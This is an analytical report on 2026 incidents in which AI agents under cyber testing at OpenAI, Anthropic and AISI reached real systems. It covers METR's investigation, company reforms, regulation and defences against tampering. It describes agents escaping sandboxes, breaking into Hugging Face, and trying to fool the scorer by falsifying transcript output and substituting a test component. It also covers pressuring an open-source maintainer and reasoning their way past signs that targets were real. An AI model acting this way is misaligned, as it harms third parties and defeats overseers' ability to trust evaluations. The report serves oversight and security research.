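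OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the known holes and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within a day. The repairs had not changed the model's behaviour. The research model behind most of the later activity had trained during the weeks when agents could use the store to talk to each other and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common over one of that model's training runs.

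### The attack and its discovery

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to one computing cluster and copied four private code repositories. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face, reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Fortune dates the attack from 9 July, two days before the first break-in that OpenAI records, probably because the earlier date includes preparations.

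Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its anomaly-detection system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged it. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but said the company did not know which model the agents used. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement.

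An intruder with this much access to the largest public model registry might have been able to alter models that other people download. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and checked that its published software was clean. OpenAI says that agents changed one private Hugging Face code repository, but that the change never reached a live product.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect its own models. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, where agents were breaking into more of the infrastructure. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them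 during its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's systems and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident. OpenAI might have taken longer if the agents had not later set off an alarm at OpenAI.

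OpenAI started stopping ExploitGym runs on the afternoon of 19 July, had blocked the benchmark completely by the 20th, and disclosed the incident on the 21st. A developer can't reliably withdraw a model unless it knows where every copy is running. On 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July the company found another checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too.

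### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a Redwood Research colleague to investigate the agents' behaviour. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of the internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through the board and about 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents used the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

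Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI says that no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, they came up

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as often as the other 700. This fits the earlier evidence that models cheat more when they can't succeed honestly. OpenAI also found that agents with larger budgets for reasoning were more likely to join the board, so persistence probably contributed.

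Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that scoring would also include a check of their transcripts to see how they got the flag, so they spent days trying to defeat that check. METR believes that OpenAI had not implemented it and that agents could have passed by just submitting the flag.

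Most agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. METR used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

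OpenAI's account puts more emphasis than METR's on the agents' search for solutions. The difference matters because learning how to fool the scorer, unlike looking up answers, is preparation for tampering. METR's account is more convincing, since many agents had already concluded that their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own task, so that the others would learn something. In one exchange, an agent pressed another to go ahead because the result could help hundreds of others. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, which may explain this behavior, but METR did not investigate the training.

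Agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. At least one refused to take part for that reason, and another chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

### What the agents managed to change

The agents tried to interfere with the targets, the scoring and the records:

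| Part of the test | What agents attempted | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | Replacing a target with a version they could break into | Substituted a trusted test component in the shared store |
| Scoring | Making the scorer accept a false success | Learned part of how OpenAI ran the scorer |
| Transcripts | Falsifying new entries and erasing old ones | Falsified some output in at least 96 transcripts |

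The model under test carried out a supply-chain attack by replacing a trusted component with an altered one. OpenAI confirmed that the altered version had replaced the trusted one in the store, but found no evidence that any test run had fetched or used it. If a run had used it, the agent could have controlled the system it was supposed to break into, and its success would not have shown that it could break in.

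The 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, contained output that did not come from the command the agent appeared to have run. In one trial, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique, and no agent that had used it to fake a complete solution. The true number of affected transcripts is probably higher, because METR's automated search missed at least one case the investigators knew about.

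METR saw no agent succeed in changing or deleting earlier entries in the authoritative transcripts. Some agents edited logs inside their own sandboxes, but these were not the records OpenAI gave the investigators.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false output in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI meant only changes to existing entries. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not ask about the wording. OpenAI had reviewed METR's drafts and could have explained the difference.

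The false output also makes rescoring saved transcripts a weaker check, because the transcripts may be wrong. To detect that, an investigator needs a separate record of what the computer did, kept where the agent can't reach it.

The strongest example of control over a live test came on 19 July, when, according to OpenAI's list of key events, agents took over the connection points for a running ExploitGym challenge that other agents were using. The list also records a flag captured about half an hour later, which it describes as a solution to the intended challenge. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two events belonged to the same run or whether the takeover affected any result. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so no independent investigator has reported on this episode.

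### How far to trust the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all of their material dated from 7 July or later. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

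The third visit changed the findings substantially. Until then the investigators had about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI's own check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. In mid-August, OpenAI gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified output, which was METR's most important finding about the integrity of the records.

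To check whether the larger set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and were able to identify the agent behind 99 of them. Given the sample size, up to about 5% of all messages could still have come from agents missing from the set, so a few important agents could be absent. The board might also be incomplete, because agents had gained administrator access to the store before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, though METR thinks it unlikely that they deleted much.

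Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. They caught it overlooking large amounts of data, inventing differences between datasets and describing malicious acts too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but say they could not rule that out. They thought a human with enough time would have done better, but no human team could have covered the material in six days.

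METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that, apart from the cases it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI later dismissed Tomek Korbak in the dispute over how he communicated with METR, which may make staff more guarded with the next outside team.

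OpenAI's incident is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off a powerful product, although the law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected this of the developers' incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to law enforcement and described it publicly before anyone had named OpenAI. OpenAI's account also includes embarrassing details, such as the decision to let a suspicious run continue.

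The main events are well established, and the numbers of agents are probably close to right. The claims about what did not happen are less certain. METR found obvious falsification but no subtle falsification. The second finding is less reliable because METR was searching records that agents were trying to corrupt, with help from a model that was itself unreliable.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet during tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. All three happened in or through test environments run by an outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompts, the models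 had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised that the company's systems were real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious Python package mentioned earlier. It noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
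- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the activity.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out. Anthropic reports no coordination between them and no attempt to alter a score or a record. The incidents matter for evaluation because staff wrongly believed for months that the sandboxes contained the models, and nobody checked closely enough to discover the error.

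Anthropic initially called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models arguably had good reason to think that everything they saw was simulated, because the prompt had told them so. This is a fair defence of their early actions, but it does little to justify Opus 4.7 continuing after it recognised a real company.

Anthropic soon changed its position. In an update on its reforms, it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and also to two alignment problems, including motivated reasoning. In September it published a fuller reassessment. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company regretted using Claude's own statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

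The new evidence came partly from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the information that the original had received during its attack. Outside the context of the task, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, the original recognised that it was dealing with real systems in only 1% of its actions. It attributed what it saw to the simulation in 72% of them and ignored whether the systems were real in the other 27%.

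The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer a question that the original could ignore, but it still shows that the model could often read the evidence correctly when it had no task to complete. The misconfiguration allowed the model to reach real systems, and the model's biased reasoning helps explain why it kept attacking them.

METR's findings about motive relied heavily on what agents wrote in their reasoning, but a model's explanation can mislead investigators as well as monitors, even if the model isn't trying to deceive them. According to noze, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

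The July count was also too low because the first review missed a break-in by an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the break-in. Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Anthropic says this search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

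The wider search is reassuring, but the company relied on one of its own models for much of it. Reviewing many runs also doesn't guarantee complete coverage. In the January case, the first review missed a whole batch of relevant transcripts, so searching the other 141,006 more carefully would not have found the break-in.

### AISI's test on the open internet

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Staff traced them to a cybersecurity test they had run 122 times on seven models. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August.

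AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would take such actions elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

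In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier to stop the agent.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber filters. No agent escaped its sandbox or attacked AISI's systems, whereas in the earlier AISI test a model tried to get into the evaluation systems. The failure was in the design of the test, which let capable agents reach the public without close supervision. Pinsent Masons notes that the agents also had no explicit instructions about what they must not do on the internet.

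Some runs had faulty prompts that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faults can't explain all the misbehavior. AISI has not decided how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Its first account of the evidence was mixed, and it was more cautious about the models' beliefs than Anthropic had been five days earlier.

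### Attempts, effects and release decisions

Only the OpenAI incident includes documented attempts by models to change their own evaluation:

| Incident | Attempts to change the test | Known effects on the test | Known change to a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Targets, scoring and transcripts | A substituted component, false output in transcripts and control of a live challenge | None |
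| Anthropic | None reported | Models worked outside the intended limits | None |
| AISI | None against AISI's systems | Later agents used what earlier ones had left behind | None |

The evidence for the OpenAI attempts is strong because the agents' messages, their written reasoning and the changes they left in OpenAI's systems are consistent. The agents were trying to pass their tasks. When they discussed altering transcripts, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide anything from people. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports an agent that was trying to get a model released.

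It is less clear whether the agents changed any scores. METR did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions, and many of the most active agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, before they could submit anything. OpenAI's statement that no model has ever solved the 198 hardest tasks suggests that it recorded no false passes on them, or has since discounted any it recorded. OpenAI makes no comparable statement about the other 700 tasks.

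A false pass on ExploitGym would make a model look better at hacking than it is. Because ExploitGym tests a dangerous ability, that error should lead to more safeguards, whereas the six altered records in the earlier example led to fewer. These agents might therefore have made their own release less likely by cheating successfully. The same methods would be more dangerous if a model used them to appear less capable, or to pass a test of good behaviour, where a false pass would favour release.

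No public evidence shows that tampering changed a release decision in any of these cases. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, and nobody has reported that the release of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the affected runs.

The clearest effect was that some tests became unavailable. OpenAI paused several evaluations after the July outage, then withdrew ExploitGym. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and AISI stopped the related tests five days later. These responses were sensible, but they left developers with less evidence about models' hacking skills just after those skills had caused real damage.

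## What companies disclose and what outsiders can check

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI had also invested heavily in systems that monitor its models' reasoning. In July, both companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers, and both later admitted that they had guarded evaluations less well than other work. "What this work missed was evaluations," Anthropic wrote on 31 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five days earlier, acknowledges that the company's monitors were not running on the tests behind the attack.

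Outsiders could hardly have spotted this gap from the companies' published security goals, which concentrate on the models.

### Security commitments on paper

In its undated Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI promises to maintain the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of its critical assets", which in principle covers tampering as well as theft. It names model weights, training data and customer data as assets. It doesn't list scorers or results stores, though they might also count as critical.

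OpenAI's framework lists screening, training and monitoring of employees and contractors under the heading "Insider threats". The same section includes running models in sandboxes with restricted outbound connections, so OpenAI apparently regards its own models as possible insiders. The headings in this part of the framework closely follow those in the European Commission's code of practice, so the list may reflect what regulators asked about more than OpenAI's own view of the main threats.

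OpenAI cites attack exercises, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification as verification. A SOC 2 Type II auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, while ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. These are real outside checks, but the company largely chooses which systems they cover. Full audit reports usually go only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, so the public can't tell whether an auditor has ever examined OpenAI's evaluation harness.

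Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, decisions about safeguards stay inside the company. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, introduced in 2026, sets a security goal of "Preventing theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models." This covers integrity more explicitly than ASL-3, the security standard Anthropic put into effect in May 2025, which concerned the theft of weights. ASL-3 covered theft by ordinary employees but excluded sophisticated insiders, roughly those who already had lasting access to systems holding the weights or could obtain it. Those insiders are also the people best placed to swap a checkpoint.

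Anthropic uses outside testers, and its *Voluntary Commitments* page names AISI, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, tests of its safeguards by CAISI and AISI materially improved its security. Such tests are a useful check on deployment controls, but testing a filter from outside would not reveal that an employee had edited an evaluation score.

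The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. The levels are based on RAND's and are meant to prevent the exfiltration of model weights. The framework covers insiders mainly through RAND's scale, which first includes them at SL3.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
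| Document | Frontier Governance Framework, undated | Frontier Safety Roadmap, 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
| Integrity in the security goal | Yes, for "critical assets" | Yes, for models | Mainly theft of weights |
| Insiders in scope | Employees, contractors and, in effect, models | Employees, but not sophisticated insiders (ASL-3, 2025) | Through RAND's levels, from SL3 |
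| Evaluation systems in the security goal | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Outside checks | Security auditors and certifiers | Government bodies and METR test models and safeguards | No outside security verifier named |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would score only 51%. The study graded what companies promised, so a high score would not show that they kept those promises.

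### OpenAI's reforms

OpenAI announced its changes in stages. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The pause applied to OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which give a person or program access all the time. Cutting them back is one of the few reforms that help against human insiders as well as models, because fewer accounts can then change a file at any given moment.

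The company also now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. As written, this rule closes the gap that the company admitted to after the attack. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so managers will be tempted to exempt some tests.

In September, OpenAI set up a process for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case for review. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees can appeal a decision not to publish to senior leaders, so the company still makes the final decision.

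Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers "should" have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is much weaker than a deadline.

OpenAI then took frontier training off the internet, Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the new containment also covers internal evaluation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and it reports that they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated.

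On 18 November the company brought these measures together in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages with different protections:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
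| External deployment | The public uses it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Classifiers here are programs that judge whether a request or action is dangerous. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. This review is the most important of the reforms for release decisions, because an internal model can access the company's source code and Slack messages well before any customer sees it. But the reviewers depend on the test results they receive, so if somebody has altered those results, an extra review could lead them to approve the wrong model with more confidence.

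OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including evaluations. The system addresses a problem from July, when OpenAI believed it had shut down all work on one family of models and then found another checkpoint running. It stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. Output also stops if the halt system itself fails.

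### Anthropic's reforms

Anthropic found that its tests had largely relied on a single defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes.

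The company searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for escapes. In evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. It was still fixing the misconfigurations at the end of August.

Because an outside partner's environment had been involved in its incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt common rules:

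- Tests run without internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- Evaluators confirm that each task has a solution, since models often stray outside the rules when they can't succeed.
- Prompts state boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
- A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise stops any run that breaks them.

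Anthropic says it also follows these rules internally. Unlike most of the published goals, the rules are specific enough for an inspector to check. However, the evaluators do much of the checking themselves, and the company set out no independent inspection of whether they comply.

As part of its broader security programme, Anthropic reduced the number of staff and software accounts that can access weights or customer data at any time, but it has not published a similar reduction for accounts that can change evaluation scores or scorers. It also uses automated tools to review changes to infrastructure code before they take effect, which would help protect evaluations if the rule covers the evaluation harness.

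Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Staff later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use longer.

### A promise and a working control

A company can describe a control accurately and still suffer the incident that the control should have prevented. The control has to cover the right system, detect or block the problem there, and prompt somebody to act in time. If the chances of these are *c*, *d* and *r*, each assuming that the earlier steps succeed, the chance of stopping an incident is

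*c* × *d* × *r*.

With invented values of 80%, 90% and 70%, that comes to about 50%. Readers mostly learn from a written commitment that the company wants *c* to be high. In the July attack, *c* was zero for OpenAI's monitors, so how well they worked elsewhere made no difference.

Testing a control helps, but a successful test shows only that the control withstood the attacks the testers tried. In July, OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that the company had tested and validated.

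The response to an alert also has to work under pressure. In August, OpenAI published a rule that staff should pause an activity if it triggers one of the most severe alerts and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, an agent in training got through a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. The published rule did not lead to a stop within half an hour, possibly because staff did not class the alert as one of the most severe or at first thought it was false.

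OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. The 35-second limit would have made little difference in September, because it runs from the decision to stop, and the delay was in making that decision. OpenAI now says a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, which should help much more.

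Companies' accounts are most credible when they admit mistakes, since a company gains little by inventing its own. Claims in the company's favour need more support. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the same kinds of behaviour. Even if they would have caught that incident, this is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

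Disclosures can also come late. The earliest of the six cases OpenAI published in September 2026 dated from October 2025. The new six-day limit applies to cases the company considers ready to disclose, so it doesn't limit how long a case takes to reach that point.

Readers could judge much more from figures than from further promises. A company could publish the number of severe alerts it received, the share that staff resolved or paused within 30 minutes, and the share of its evaluations that had no monitoring.

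### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the closest thing yet to an industry-wide audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on what confidential information it could release, and then wrote the public report.

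METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them very robust. METR's later *Progress Report* (2026) explained that agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The July attack fits that warning, since OpenAI's agents operated for days before the company understood what they were doing.

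The arrangement had two advantages over most outside testing. METR examined internal models whether or not their developers planned to release them, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it.

The companies had considerable power over the evidence. Each could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR noted a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. Companies could also withdraw without any public announcement at any time before they approved the use of their information.

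This right to leave could make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, three have serious problems, and two of those three withdraw. Readers would see one company with serious problems among eight, or 12.5%, when the true figure was 30%. These numbers are invented. Nothing suggests that a company withdrew from METR's pilot, but readers would have no way of knowing if one had.

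METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its main assessment. It explains that its work depends on good relations with developers. Financial auditors also depend on their clients, but they follow outside standards and can usually rely on the law to make clients cooperate, whereas METR had to design its own process and persuade each company to keep participating.

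The report deserves considerable weight on the question it addressed, but it doesn't establish whether a human employee could alter a test result or whether each company releases the same checkpoint it tested. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026, and asking for the change history of a few scorers would be a modest addition to it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law more closely, is due to take effect in January 2027.

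| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced models and their physical infrastructure | A published account of how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised change or transfer | Similar to California |
| Insider risk | The code covers staff, contractors and models | Covers internal as well as external parties | Similar to California |
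| Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection under the EU's whistleblower directive | Protection for employees who manage critical safety risks, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers | No special protection in the act |

SB 53 addresses integrity more directly than most company goals do, because it covers unauthorised modification of weights as well as theft. It requires companies to publish their approach and follow it, but sets no minimum standard of security. The Act is worded more generally, but the code, which all three companies have signed, gives details. Neither SB 53's duty on weights nor the Act's cybersecurity duty specifically mentions scorers or stored test results.

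A falsified score might not trigger an incident report either. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights, or changes to them, count as a critical safety incident only if they cause death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An engineer's edits to six results would normally fall outside these definitions until somebody suffered catastrophic harm. The code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, but an authorised user changing a database may not look like a breach.

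Outsiders will learn little from individual reports in any case. California keeps them confidential and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

Whistleblower protection matters more for falsification, because colleagues may be the only people who notice it. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It doesn't specifically protect disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue when OpenAI dismissed three researchers. The EU directive also covers contractors and people who work for suppliers, which suits AI evaluation better because a contractor may run the test.

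SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

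OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers to secure the systems they control and to support independent assessments. This is consistent with the company's recent reforms, though OpenAI has an interest in shaping rules it will have to follow.

The first big test of the European rules may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

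Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. The argument is stronger for OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model also involved in the attack. If the Commission goes ahead, it can demand documents and evaluate models itself under powers it has held since August, and the companies could not quietly withdraw as participants in METR's pilot could.

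## Protections and the evidence for them

Most technical protections against tampering come from ordinary software security, and none of them stops all four kinds of actor. Each also relies on assumptions that give an attacker another target.

| Protection | Whom it mainly hinders | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and provenance records | Outsiders and suppliers who alter a file after signing | An honest signer and a sound file |
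| Two-person approval | A lone insider or AI agent, or an outsider with one stolen account | A second person who understands the change and is independent of the first |
| Separate teams to build, test and release | Insiders with a stake in the result | Separate accounts and separate managers |
| Isolated test machines | The model under test | No unknown flaws or forgotten connections |
| Tamper-evident logs | Anyone who edits records later | Entries that were true when written |
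| Confidential computing (hardware that shields a running program) | Outsiders, cloud suppliers and system administrators | Trustworthy chips in guarded buildings |
| Attested evaluations (tests with a hardware-signed result) | Insiders at the developer or the evaluator | Trustworthy chips and a sound test |

### What a signature proves

Sigstore is an open-source system for signing software. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how it works:

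1. The publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one at GitHub, and receives a certificate that soon expires.
2. The publisher's software hashes the files and signs the hash.
3. The signature goes into Rekor, a public log that *ARGO-SLSA* (2025) describes as tamper-resistant.

A user hashes the downloaded files and checks the result against the signature and the log. Nobody has to guard a signing key for years, but anyone who takes over the publisher's account can sign as the publisher. The OpenSSF model-signing tools apply the same method to a whole directory of model files.

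SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for provenance. Its records identify the system that built a file and list the instructions, settings and dependencies it used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

A valid signature shows that a file is the one somebody signed. It doesn't show that the file was sound or that the signer was honest. The four attacks on software suppliers illustrate the difference:

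| Attack | Would a signature check have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | No. The company itself signed the tampered updates. |
| XZ Utils | No. Jia Tan had the right to publish new versions. |
| PyTorch nightly | Yes, if the installer had insisted on PyTorch's own signature. |
| LiteLLM | Probably, if users had required a signature from the official release process and the attacker bypassed that process, as the maintainers believe. |

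Signature checks might have stopped two of the four, but not the two that stayed hidden longest.

Provenance records have the same weakness. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, a related framework, only shift trust from the file to whoever vouches for it. They suggest splitting model production into steps, so that anyone could repeat the predictable ones, such as format conversion and compression, and compare hashes. Only training would then have to be taken on trust.

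Checking a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing the files looks feasible. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting made the compressed files they tested identical on every platform they tried. The setting raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.06%. But an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the compression step. If the original weights contain a backdoor, a faithful compressed copy may well contain it too.

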